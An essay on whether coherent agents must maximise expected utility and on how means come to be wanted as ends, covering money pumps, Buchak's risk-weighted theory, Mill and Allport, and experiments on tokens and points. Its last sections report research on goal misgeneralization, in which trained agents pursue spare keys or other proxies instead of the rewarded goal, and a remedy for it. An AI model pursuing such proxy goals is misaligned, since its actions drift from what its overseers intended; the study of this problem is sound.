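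## Is an agent with coherent ends bound to maximise expected utility?

People who play safe with tokens lower their chance of winning the only prize, so they choose badly by their own ends. It is less clear what someone does wrong if she plays safe with the prizes themselves. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example based on a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A woman prefers $1 million for sure to a half chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she may get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize.

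No utility function fits both preferences. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, the first requires *u*(1) > ½*u*(3). The second requires ⅓*u*(3) > ⅔*u*(1), or equivalently ½*u*(3) > *u*(1). She has broken the independence axiom, because each gamble in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of getting the matching option in the first.

Many philosophers regard decision theory as a theory of how to take the best means to one's ends. To show that this woman is irrational in that sense, they need something like the following argument:

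1. An agent has ends.
2. Gambles are means to those ends.
3. If her preferences between gambles break the axioms, someone can lead her, through choices she makes willingly, to a result that is worse by her own ends.
4. Therefore, she should have preferences that obey the axioms.

The argument has to be about gambles over complete outcomes, because the agent with two keys and two doors violated the independence axiom in her preferences over keys without being irrational.

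### Paying for what one already has

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with intransitive preferences pays for a thing she could have kept for free. In a 1955 example that Gustafsson retells, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her first offer back and has lost $60.

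If she knows about all three swaps in advance, she can protect herself by backward induction. She would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would mean paying to return to the full professorship. She would rather stay an assistant professor, so she stops after one swap.

The dean can get round this by asking for money at the start. For $20, he will let her keep the full professorship and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post if he offered it, so she would take the associate post first. Refusing to pay therefore means becoming an associate professor, and she would rather pay the $20. Yet she could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

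*Money Pump with Foresight* describes an earlier pump that works against people who plan ahead, provided that the exploiter is persistent. Critics objected that backward induction requires an agent to trust her future rationality even after she has acted irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem with a pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the bargaining, as in the example with the dean.

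A similar scheme works on the woman who likes a sure million. Suppose she has a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million. Before the draw, a broker says that if she reaches the toss, he will offer her $1 million for her place in it, unless she pays him $100 now.

She knows that she would accept the million, because she prefers it to a half chance of $3 million. Refusing to pay would therefore give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She pays the $100 because, even after paying it, she prefers her ticket to that chance.

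| | Doesn't get through | Gets through, loses the toss | Gets through, wins the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pays the broker | −$100 | −$100 | $2,999,900 |
| Refuses both offers | $0 | $0 | $3,000,000 |

Whatever happens, she ends up $100 worse off than if she had refused both offers.

Gustafsson constructs money pumps against people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. Someone who always tries first to avoid the worst outcome, and looks at better outcomes only to break ties, violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. Nobody can force a sure loss on her. An exploiter can only get her to pay a fixed fee for a tiny chance that he will have to give her something.

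Few people will ever meet such a dean or broker. Gustafsson answers that if certain preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. That is plausible if the loss reveals a conflict already in her preferences. But if the only thing wrong with them is that they can cost her money, she has little reason to change them if she will never meet the broker.

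### Hammond's two conditions

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence, without relying on an exploiter, from two conditions on how an agent makes a series of choices. The first is that she keeps to her plans, and so does what she would have chosen if she had settled everything at the start. The second is that she judges each choice only by what is still possible.

To see how the two conditions lead to independence, suppose an agent prefers A to B. She will get to choose between them if a coin lands heads, and will get C if it lands tails. Once the coin has landed heads, C is no longer possible, so by the second condition she chooses A, just as she would if there had been no coin. By the first condition, she would also have chosen this plan before the toss. So she must prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. The same reasoning works for a coin with any bias.

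Hammond later proved a similar result, that preferences pass his test of "prerationality" if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. The sure-thing principle, which comes from Savage, is roughly that if one act is at least as good as another whichever of two events occurs, it is at least as good overall. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond concedes that his earlier work did not deal satisfactorily with events of probability zero. These events are a problem because what an agent plans to do after one adds nothing to her expected utility, so a careless plan looks as good as a careful one.

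Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the two conditions are attractive for incompatible reasons. If an agent should do well by her preferences between the gambles still open to her, she should judge each choice by what is still possible, but it doesn't matter whether the result matches her earlier plan. If she should instead do well by her preferences between the gambles that were open at the start, she should keep to the plan, but what might have happened still matters to her choice. Neither standard supports both conditions. If Thoma is right, Hammond's theorem gives no reason to adopt the independence axiom to someone who doesn't already accept it.

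This objection doesn't apply to the broker's scheme. The woman with the ticket gets less money in every case, and we can see that this is bad for her without deciding which of her preferences between gambles sets the standard.

### Sticking to a plan

The American philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can avoid such losses by being resolute. Before the draw, the woman decides to refuse both of the broker's offers. If she gets through, she turns down the million because she planned to. She keeps her one-in-three chance of $3 million and saves the fee, without giving up either of the preferences that violated the axiom. But she violates Hammond's second condition, since without the plan she would have taken the million.

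*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that defends this approach, compares it to honouring a commitment that was worth making but has become burdensome. The essay also suggests predicting one's own later choices as another way to escape money pumps. But the woman with the ticket paid the broker because she predicted her later choice.

The standard reply is that resolute choice makes no sense when the agent has to carry it out. Once she has got through, she prefers the million, and her preference is supposed to take account of everything she cares about. The purpose of the plan was to keep a one-in-three chance of $3 million, but she now has to choose between a half chance of it and a sure million. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to act against her preference then. If she changes her preference to fit the plan, she has admitted that her original preferences were the problem.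 If she begins to value sticking to the plan for its own sake, she is caring about something that no longer serves any purpose.

But sometimes what might have happened does seem to matter. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either, so she breaks the independence axiom. If Abigail wins the toss, her mother gives her the treat and doesn't toss again. Gustafsson's explanation is that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. When the outcomes are described that way, her preferences satisfy the axiom.

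The woman with the ticket could likewise say that getting nothing is worse for her when she has turned down a sure million, because she would regret it. But as with Emily and the mugs, a theorist could excuse almost any choice this way. Gustafsson limits this defence by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Under this rule, the mother's concern for fairness counts, but loyalty to a pointless plan does not. However, applying the rule requires deciding which ends are reasonable, and the argument was supposed to take the agent's ends as given.

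### Weighing risk

The premise that gambles are means doesn't settle how to compare them. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both take $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to treat both like Alice, by giving each a utility function that flattens as the amount of money rises.

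This explanation has implausible implications when the stakes are higher. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Many people would turn down the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining $1 billion.

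In Buchak's view, an agent's ends and beliefs leave open how she should pursue those ends. She also has to decide how far to accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Buchak represents this with a risk function *r*, which turns the probability of an improvement into the weight the agent gives it. For a gamble that yields *x*₂ with probability *p* and otherwise a worse outcome *x*₁, the risk-weighted expected utility is

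$$REU = u(x_1) + r(p)\,\bigl[u(x_2) - u(x_1)\bigr]$$

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that Bob's risk function is *r*(*p*) = *p*² and that each dollar has a utility of 1. The toss for $100 is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 to him, so he prefers the $50.

The theory can also fit the woman who likes a sure million, though *p*² won't do it. Suppose her utility is the amount in millions and her risk function is *r*(*p*) = 0.3*p* + 0.7*p*²:

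| Gamble | Weight on the prize | Risk-weighted value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 chance of $3 million | 0.325 | 0.975 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 chance of $1 million | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.667 |
| 1/3 chance of $3 million | 0.178 | 0.533 | 1 |

She prefers the sure million in the first pair and the chance of $3 million in the second. Her utility for each prize is the same throughout, so the theory doesn't have to include regret in the outcomes.

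Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, describes her theory as a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. It therefore has to deal with the broker. In another 2015 paper, Briggs objects that agents who break the sure-thing principle can follow a strategy that does worse than some alternative in every state of the world, as the woman with the ticket does. Buchak can reply that such agents should be resolute, but then her theory faces the difficulties of resolute choice.

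*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the different worry that an agent who departs from expected utility has preferences between acts that don't match her own estimates of their value. Buchak could answer that an estimate of how much an act will yield doesn't settle how to rank it against a safer one. For example, Bob estimates that the toss will bring him $50 on average but still prefers the certain $50.

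Thoma and the Canadian philosopher Jonathan Weisberg object that the theory gets its appeal from single gambles but applies to all the gambles an agent faces in her life, taken together. This matters because valuing gambles together can give a different result from valuing each one separately and adding the values. With more than two outcomes, Buchak weights each increase in value by applying *r* to the chance of getting at least that much. If Bob considers two tosses for $100 together, he has a 3/4 chance of at least $100 and a 1/4 chance of $200. The pair is worth 0.75² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = 62.5, or 31.25 per toss, compared with 25 for a toss considered alone. By the same method, a hundred tosses are worth about 47 each.

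So if Bob treats each small gamble as one of the many he will take over his life, he should behave almost like an expected utility maximiser, and the theory no longer explains the caution about small bets that it was meant to explain. If he takes them one at a time, he needs a reason to consider them separately. The objection is weaker against choosing a sure million, since few people face that choice more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative theory, published by Bottomley and Williamson in 2024, in which an agent's attitude to risk can vary with how much utility is at stake.

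### What an agent's desires require of her

Thoma agrees with Buchak that ends leave room for different attitudes to risk, but goes further. Decision theorists usually judge whether an agent acts rationally by her preferences between gambles. Thoma thinks the standard should be her more basic desires for features of outcomes, such as having money or being free of pain. Preferences between gambles are one way of trying to satisfy those desires, and several sets of preferences may do so equally well.

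In one of her examples, someone who wants only muffins has to decide whether to give up 40 of them for an even chance of 100. Even if every muffin matters equally to that person, either choice seems a reasonable way of pursuing muffins, though giving up 99 for the same chance would not be.

Desires about outcomes do rule out some choices. Suppose someone offers a subway passenger a free coffee if it rains. If she wants coffee and the offer changes nothing else, refusing it leaves her with less of what she wants if it rains and no more if it doesn't. Even this conclusion depends on her not valuing certainty for its own sake. If she did, she might prefer a journey she could predict exactly to one with a chance of coffee.

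Thoma also accepts that it is irrational to end up with less of what one wants however things turn out when one could have avoided this by reasonable choices. The woman who pays the broker has therefore acted irrationally. She could avoid this by adopting the independence axiom, but she could also keep her usual preferences and turn down the million on this occasion. If all she wants is money, a half chance of $3 million is a reasonable way to pursue it, so turning down the million doesn't go against her ends.

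This directly answers Gustafsson, who takes the agent's preference for the sure million to sum up everything she cares about. On Thoma's view, that preference is only one of several acceptable ways of pursuing money, so she can set it aside without giving up anything she wants. She can also go back to it tomorrow, so changing it today doesn't amount to admitting it was a mistake.

Some people also want their choices to be stable, so that they would choose the same way between two things next week or when other options are available. Someone with this desire has a reason to avoid the broker's trap by adopting preferences that obey the axiom, because changing her mind just for that occasion would frustrate the desire. Thoma concludes that the main requirements of expected utility theory apply only to agents who want this stability, and that other agents may break the axioms as long as they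 avoid the losses.

Avoiding the losses by adjusting one's preferences may be hard in practice, because the agent has to notice each trap in time, and people forget earlier offers and can't foresee later ones. Thoma mentions this advantage of stable preferences but sets it aside, because it disappears if the agent knows every choice she will face. She also grants that if an agent treats her whole life as one series of choices, adjusting her preferences for that series is hardly different from obeying the axiom all the time. Stable preferences may therefore be a good policy for many people who don't want them for their own sake, but that doesn't mean rationality requires them.

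### Ends that can't be compared

The argument for expected utility starts from an agent who has ends, but she may be unable to rank them. Suppose a woman has a voucher for a flight to see her brother and could swap it for a voucher for violin lessons. She has no view about how seeing her brother compares with learning the violin. She isn't indifferent, because adding £5 to one of the vouchers wouldn't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces many such cases to conflicts between ethical values or between different parts of a person's welfare.

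We can model her by listing all the rankings she is undecided between and counting her as preferring one thing to another only if every ranking agrees. Suppose there are two rankings. The flight is worth 5 on both, while the lessons are worth 3 on one and 7 on the other, so the lessons have no single worth as a means. A voucher that can be used for either is worth 5 on the first ranking and 7 on the second, so on both rankings it is at least as good as a voucher for only the flight or only the lessons. She can therefore value flexibility even if she can't compare the ends.

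Someone could exploit her if she swapped the flight for the lessons, and then the lessons for the flight minus £5. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her £5 worse off. Nothing forces her to make the second swap, though, and she can avoid the danger by refusing the first. Gustafsson suggests that she follow a rule of precaution and avoid any option that might lead to something worse than the alternative but can't lead to anything better.

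He then constructs a pump that uses this rule against her. Suppose she has the flight voucher and knows that she will get these offers in order, with the bargaining ending as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the flight voucher and pay £5.
2. Keep the flight voucher and pay £10.
3. Swap it for the lessons.
4. Swap it for the lessons and pay £5.

At the last offer, she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the lessons minus £5, which is worse than the lessons alone, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the lessons. So she would accept the third offer. At the second, she would be choosing between the flight minus £10 and the lessons, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her £10 instead of £5, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the flight minus £5. So she accepts the first offer, paying £5 to keep a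 voucher she could have kept for nothing.

Resolute choice is more convincing here than it was for the woman with the ticket. The traveller can plan to refuse all four offers and keep to this plan without acting against a preference. Gustafsson objects that it wouldn't be irrational for her to drop the plan at the last offer, so she can't rule out doing so. That is true, but a person who knows she tends to keep her plans has little reason to worry about this pump. The case against incomplete preferences is therefore weaker than the case against cyclic ones. Thoma reports that most decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences. They think it is enough if the agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

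### How wealth grows

Ergodicity economics, the approach of a group of researchers around the physicist Ole Peters, gives a different answer to which gambles an agent should accept. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the agent should maximise the average of a function of wealth that follows from how wealth changes over time, not from her tastes. If gains and losses multiply her wealth, she should maximise the average of its logarithm, and if they add to it or subtract from it, she should maximise the average of wealth itself.

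Suppose someone with £1,000 can repeatedly bet everything on a coin toss that raises her wealth by 50 per cent or lowers it by 40 per cent. Her average wealth grows by 5 per cent per toss, because 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. After 100 tosses, the average is over £131,000. But one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if she wins half of the 100 tosses, she has £1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about £5. A few very lucky sequences account for the high average. The average change in the logarithm of her wealth reflects the typical loss. It is 0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.6 ≈ −0.05 per toss, so maximising the expected logarithm of wealth means not playing.

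If each toss instead added £50 or took away £40, however much she had, she would gain £5 per toss on average, and her wealth would almost certainly grow over many tosses. She should then accept, provided she can cover a run of losses.

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that someone who follows this approach breaks independence without being exploitable, because her utility function changes with the kind of gamble she faces. But maximising the average logarithm of wealth is a case of maximising expected utility, so she obeys the axiom within each setting. Her function changes between settings because the same £1,000 leads to different things in each, just as a key's worth depends on what is in the chest.

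The logarithm is therefore a derived utility of money, and it is correct only when the agent can repeat the gamble many times, her gains and losses compound, and she cares about how fast her wealth grows in the long run. If she has £1,000 today and needs £1,500 tomorrow for an operation, the toss gives her an even chance of having it. If she has no other way to get the money, she should take the bet, even though its long-run growth rate is negative.

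## When a means is wanted for its own sake

A woman saving for an operation can stop once she has enough to pay the surgeon. Some people keep wanting money after they have bought everything they planned to buy, and dislike spending it even on things they enjoy. Money seems to have acquired final value for them.

The chest owner's key was worth 7 units to her as a means. Suppose she has also grown fond of keys, so that having one is worth 2 units to her whatever it opens. Her key is now worth 9. If she learns that a thief has emptied the chest, the key's worth falls to 2 instead of 0.

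She may also want more keys than she can use. As a means, a second identical key was worth nothing to her if she couldn't lose the first. If she likes each key for itself, the second is worth 2, and so is the hundredth. A collector may want only one key of each kind, but then her taste sets the limit, not the number of locks. Wolfe's chimpanzee Moos, who worked far less for poker chips when he already had thirty, seems to have wanted them mainly as a means.

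### What the rest of the plan rules out

Wanting a key for itself can also put her other plans at risk. Suppose the chest is buried and she has the map but no key. A locksmith offers her a key in exchange for the map. If she wants a key only to get the jewels, she refuses, because she will never find the chest without the map. If she cares only about having a key, she accepts. If she wants the jewels but is also mildly fond of keys, her choice depends on her chance of getting a key some other way. For example, if the key is worth 2 to her in itself and the jewels 10, she accepts only if that chance is below one in six.

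Cases like this have led some AI researchers to propose building artificial agents whose goals are all like subgoals, with no final end above them. They reason that someone pursuing a subgoal has to leave intact whatever the rest of the plan needs, and if she can't foresee what it will need, she should be careful with anything that might be useful. If other people are working on the same project, she should also put tools back where they expect to find them and tell them what she is doing. An agent pursuing its only final end has no such reasons once that end is secure. An agent whose goals were all like subgoals would act as if it were one worker among many on a plan it didn't know, and would avoid using up things that most plans require.

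The argument is right about the map, but critics doubted that it extends to people with different ends. The owner protects her own map because it serves her plan. She has no similar reason to spare a stranger's map. If a rival is after the same jewels, she does better to keep quiet and get the only spade.

It is also unclear what would restrain an agent with no final end. The owner knows not to trade the map because she can check whether she would still reach the jewels. An agent with no final end cannot make that check, so it would need general restrictions, and these might forbid too much. For example, they might forbid smashing the lock, which spoils the chest for every later use but is sometimes the best plan. Defenders of the proposal replied that very different plans depend on many of the same things, so an agent could learn what to leave alone without knowing the end. The 2025 proposal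 left open what the restrictions would be.

### Mill, Simmel and Allport

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill used the love of money to explain how some people can desire virtue for itself, although he held that people desire only happiness as an end. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", since its worth is that of the things it will buy. Yet many people want to possess money more than they want to use it, and this desire can grow while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill attributed this to association. People who have often obtained pleasures through money come to take pleasure in having it. Money then becomes part of their happiness, so they still desire only happiness when they want money for itself.

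That last step makes Mill's theory hard to refute, because anything a person wants for its own sake counts as part of her happiness. But we can accept his account of how money becomes an end for the miser without agreeing that happiness is the only end.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900) that people fix their attention on means because many ends can be reached only through a long chain of steps. A person who kept thinking about the last step would do the earlier ones badly, so it is efficient to treat the next step as if it were the goal. Money is a step towards so many ends that people spend much of their lives treating it as a goal, and may lose sight of what it was for. Simmel also thought money appeals to misers because, unlike anything they could buy with it, it has no qualities that could disappoint them.

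*Preparing For Something That Never Happens*, an essay on the sociologist Max Weber and related thinkers, goes further and suggests that people today want unlimited means that they could use for any end, perhaps all the more because they no longer know which ends to seek. By Kreps's reasoning, though, someone who is unsure what she will want has a good instrumental reason to hold money, but no reason to hold it for ever.

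In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport named the general phenomenon *functional autonomy*. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them. A man who went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after he has become a rich banker. A craftsman may be unable to do shoddy work even when his income no longer depends on the quality. A miser may have learned thrift when he was poor and become stingier as he grew rich. Allport also cited an experiment in which rats scratched at an irritant on their ears and kept scratching after the irritation had gone.

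Another American psychologist, David McClelland, objected in 1942 that such cases might only be slow extinction, the gradual fading of a learned response that is no longer rewarded. The rats' scratching does look more like a habit than a new purpose. Allport's examples show that a want can outlast its original reason, but they don't show why.

### A stale value, a new end or a rule of thumb

The banker's longing may come from an outdated stored value. The agent that used a key to reach food was in this position after someone took the food away. It still wanted the key because the key had once led to food, but each trip that ended without food weakened that desire.

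If the key has instead become an end, the reward has changed. Suppose picking up a key now brings the agent a reward of 2. When the food disappears, the value of lifting the cushion that hides the key will still fall, but it will level off at 2. Mill's association can't change the reward through the temporal-difference rule alone, because that rule adjusts only the values of states. His theory needs another process that turns a thing associated with pleasure into a source of pleasure.

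The agent may also just be following a rule of thumb. Someone who picks up every coin she sees doesn't work out what she will buy with it, because that would take longer than picking it up. Her rule is close to Simmel's advice to treat the next step as the goal. She doesn't want coins for their own sake, and she would probably leave one on the ground if she noticed it was fake.

People seem to notice when a simple plan has lost its point. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an online essay about how people confuse means and ends, observes that they don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the store has run out. According to the essay, people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves, although the mind keeps track of them in a rather ad hoc way. People may be more likely to keep valuing money and thrift after these have lost their purpose, because few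 people adopt them as part of a single plan.

To tell the explanations apart, we could first tell the agent that the key no longer opens anything, and then let her find this out for herself, over and over:

| Why she wants the key | Someone tells her it opens nothing | She tries it many times and gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stale stored value | Still wants it at first | Slowly loses interest |
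| Rule of thumb | Loses interest once she thinks about it | Loses interest |
| New final value | Still wants it | Still wants it |

Outcome devaluation tests correspond to the middle column, so they can't distinguish a stale value from a new end. We need the last column to tell them apart, and it may take a long time to fill in. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take 69 empty trips for the door's value to fall by half. If the food had always been unreliable, the agent might also mistake many empty trips for ordinary bad luck.

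A miser is an even harder case. If he never spends his savings, what they buy can't disappoint him, so he could go his whole life valuing money on an outdated estimate of its usefulness, and this would look just like wanting it for its own sake. To tell the two apart, we would have to get him to spend some of the money and see whether he minded parting with it less afterwards.

A miser may still want his hoard as a means to something else, such as other people's admiration or a feeling of safety. An agent may also make the same choices in familiar circumstances whether the number it attaches to a key is a value or a reward, so observing someone's everyday behavior often won't show which it is.

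### Working for points

In *Medium maximization*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2003) studied a much briefer attachment to a means. They define a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. It has no value in itself, but people can trade it for something they want.

In their best-known experiment, Hsee and colleagues offered students a choice between two tasks. Six minutes of work earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream, and seven minutes earned a gallon of pistachio. Most students chose the shorter task. Other students were offered the same tasks, but earned points that they then exchanged for the same ice cream. The short task earned 60 points, which could be exchanged for vanilla, and the long one earned 100, which could be exchanged for pistachio. Most of these students chose the long task, although most people said they preferred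 vanilla.

Suppose a student values vanilla at 5 and pistachio at 4, and each minute of work lowers her utility by 0.5. The short task gives her 5 − 3 = 2 and the long one gives 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. But the short task earns 10 points per minute and the long one about 14, so the long task looks better if she considers only the points. Hsee and colleagues call this an *illusion of advantage*, because one more minute of work seems to bring a large gain but brings an ice cream she likes less.

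They identify two other illusions. One is the *illusion of certainty*, in which a medium makes an uncertain option look safe. For example, ten minutes of work might earn £3 for sure, while twelve minutes earn an even chance of £6. A cautious person takes the £3. If the longer task instead earns 60 points for sure, and 60 points buy a ticket with an even chance of £6, she may overlook the risk because she is certain to get the points. The people who were cautious with tokens in the binary lottery experiments may have made a related mistake.

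The *illusion of linearity* arises when extra work brings less and less but the points keep coming at the same rate:

| Minutes worked | Points | Chocolates the points buy | Chocolates gained in the last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 200 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 300 | 17 | 3 |

Someone counting chocolates might stop after ten minutes, but someone counting points has no obvious reason to, because they earn as many in the third period as in the first.

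None of this shows that the students wanted points for their own sake. They had no use for points after the session and probably would not have wanted to keep any. A better explanation is that they followed a rule of thumb that more points for slightly more work is usually a good deal. To check whether that was true this time, they would have had to compare two flavours of ice cream.

But the students knew what the points would buy, so knowing wasn't enough to make them use the information. If they were following a rule of thumb, asking them to choose a flavour before a task should have led many of them to choose the short task instead. A similar prompt seemed to help in Spiller and Ariely's study of Amazon credit, though the evidence was mixed.

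### Is money a tool or a drug?

People have far more experience with money than with points in an experiment, so they have had more opportunity to start wanting it for its own sake. In 2006 the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley compared two theories of why people want money. According to *tool theory*, people want it only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for other things. According to *drug theory*, money also acts on people somewhat as nicotine does, triggering motives without providing the benefits those motives evolved to secure.

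Lea and Webley accepted that money is a tool, but thought tool theory left too much unexplained. People become attached to particular coins and notes and resent it when a government replaces them. They judge sums by the number on the note even when prices have changed. They often find money unacceptable as a gift, though the recipient could buy whatever she liked best with it. Some people hoard money or work for it compulsively. Lea and Webley suggested that money draws on human instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

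A defender of tool theory can explain some of these facts differently. Someone who judges a sum by the number on the note may be relying on stored values from before prices rose. New coins are a nuisance until people learn to recognise them. A gift of money shows less thought than a well-chosen present, and the thought may be what the recipient wants. Compulsive hoarding is harder to explain, but only some people do it, so it is weak evidence about why everyone else wants money.

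The American psychiatrist George Ainslie made a different criticism in a commentary published with the article. He treated money's "drug" value as representative of all non-instrumental value. In a rich society, much of what people enjoy does little for their survival or reproduction, so the theory may not identify anything special about money. His criticism also shows that "drug" is ambiguous. Lea and Webley meant that wanting money for itself serves no biological function, but the word can also suggest that someone has mistaken a means for an end. A love of novels may serve no biological function either, but we wouldn't say that the reader has made that mistake.

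In one experiment, people treated tokens much like tools. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave tokens to half of a group of 44 Cornell University students and let the students trade. They had privately told each student how much cash a token would be worth to him or her. Since they assigned these values at random, about half of the 22 tokens should have been sold. In three rounds of trading, 12, 11 and 10 were.

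The experimenters then handed out 22 coffee mugs, which sold for $6 in the university shop. If owning a mug didn't affect how much people valued it, the students should again have traded about 11. In four rounds, they traded 4, 1, 2 and 2. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, roughly twice what the typical buyer would pay.

The students evidently hadn't become attached to the tokens, so people don't come to value a medium for itself as soon as they own some. This conclusion is fairly weak, because the students had owned the tokens for only a few minutes. The experiment also didn't test drug theory, since the students traded the tokens for money and we don't know why they wanted the money. The result for mugs is more controversial. In 2005 the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs when participants had practised with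 the pricing method and could answer anonymously.

These tokens may differ from the points in the ice-cream experiment because people could more easily see what the tokens were worth. Each student at Cornell knew a token's value in dollars and only had to compare it with a price in dollars. The students who worked for points had a number that rose from 60 to 100 as the ice cream got worse.

### Agents that collected spare keys

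Researchers can train an artificial agent with a known reward and then check whether it pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports one such test. The agent moved through mazes in a simple video game, picking up keys and using each one to open a chest. It earned reward only for opening chests, and its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys.

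The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys brought no reward and collecting them delayed the reward for opening the chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying, and left the remaining chests unopened.

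Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit chests now and then. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent still acts capably in new circumstances but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. They suggest that the agent may have learned to seek keys partly because it came across them more often than it received reward.

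By the with-and-without rule, keys were worth collecting during training. There were more chests than keys, so each extra key let the agent open another chest. In the test mazes, keys were worth collecting only up to the number of chests. An agent that had stored a single value for "getting a key" would pursue the spare keys as eagerly as the useful ones. The researchers tested the agent without letting it learn from the new mazes, so a stored value could not fall. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the agent had a stale value, a rule of thumb or, if the term applies to it at all, a new final value.

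Another of their experiments shows why it is risky to attribute any single want to such an agent. They trained agents to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, beside a wall. Each agent has a critic, which estimates the value of each situation, and an actor, which learns from those estimates and chooses what to do. After training, the critic gave its highest values to situations near the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent walked through and kept going right. If the actor had been seeking what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped at the wall.

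In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in a similar environment. They attribute the problem to ordinary training maximising average reward, which rare situations hardly affect. Suppose an agent that collects spare keys loses half the available reward in mazes with too many keys, and nothing in other mazes. If one training maze in a thousand has too many keys, the agent loses on average only 0.05 per cent of the available reward, so training has almost nothing to correct.

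Their remedy is to choose training mazes by *regret*, the difference between the reward the agent gets in a maze and the most it could have got. A second program, the adversary, searches for mazes where the regret is high. As long as the agent wastes time on spare keys, mazes with too many keys have high regret, so the adversary keeps selecting them until the agent stops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent trained perfectly in this way can misgeneralise only slightly in any maze the adversary could have chosen.

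In their experiments, most mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent collected too many keys unless at least about a tenth of the training mazes had more keys than chests. The most flexible version of the remedy worked at every proportion they tried, down to one maze in 100,000, but only if the researchers supplied the highest possible score for each maze. When the adversary had to estimate that score from the agent's own best attempts, the remedy did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that the agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with so few chests, so its best attempts gave a poor estimate of the highest possible score.

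The agents' behaviour therefore depended on how often they had met useless keys, as one would expect if they were storing values from experience. But these agents met such keys throughout training. To test whether an established preference for keys would fade, someone would have to train an agent where keys are scarce and then let it keep learning where they are plentiful.

### A key with no door

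A language model can read what a key is for, so giving it a useless key is a different kind of test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, a maze drawn in text symbols and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

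The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. On average, 97.2 per cent of its moves were still the best available, and it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs. Of the moves that weren't the best, 75 per cent went towards the key, or only about 2 per cent of all its moves.

The 75 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how often a mistaken move would go towards the key by chance. In a maze with four directions, a random wrong turn will often bring the agent closer to any given object. Putting a meaningless symbol where the key was would provide a comparison.

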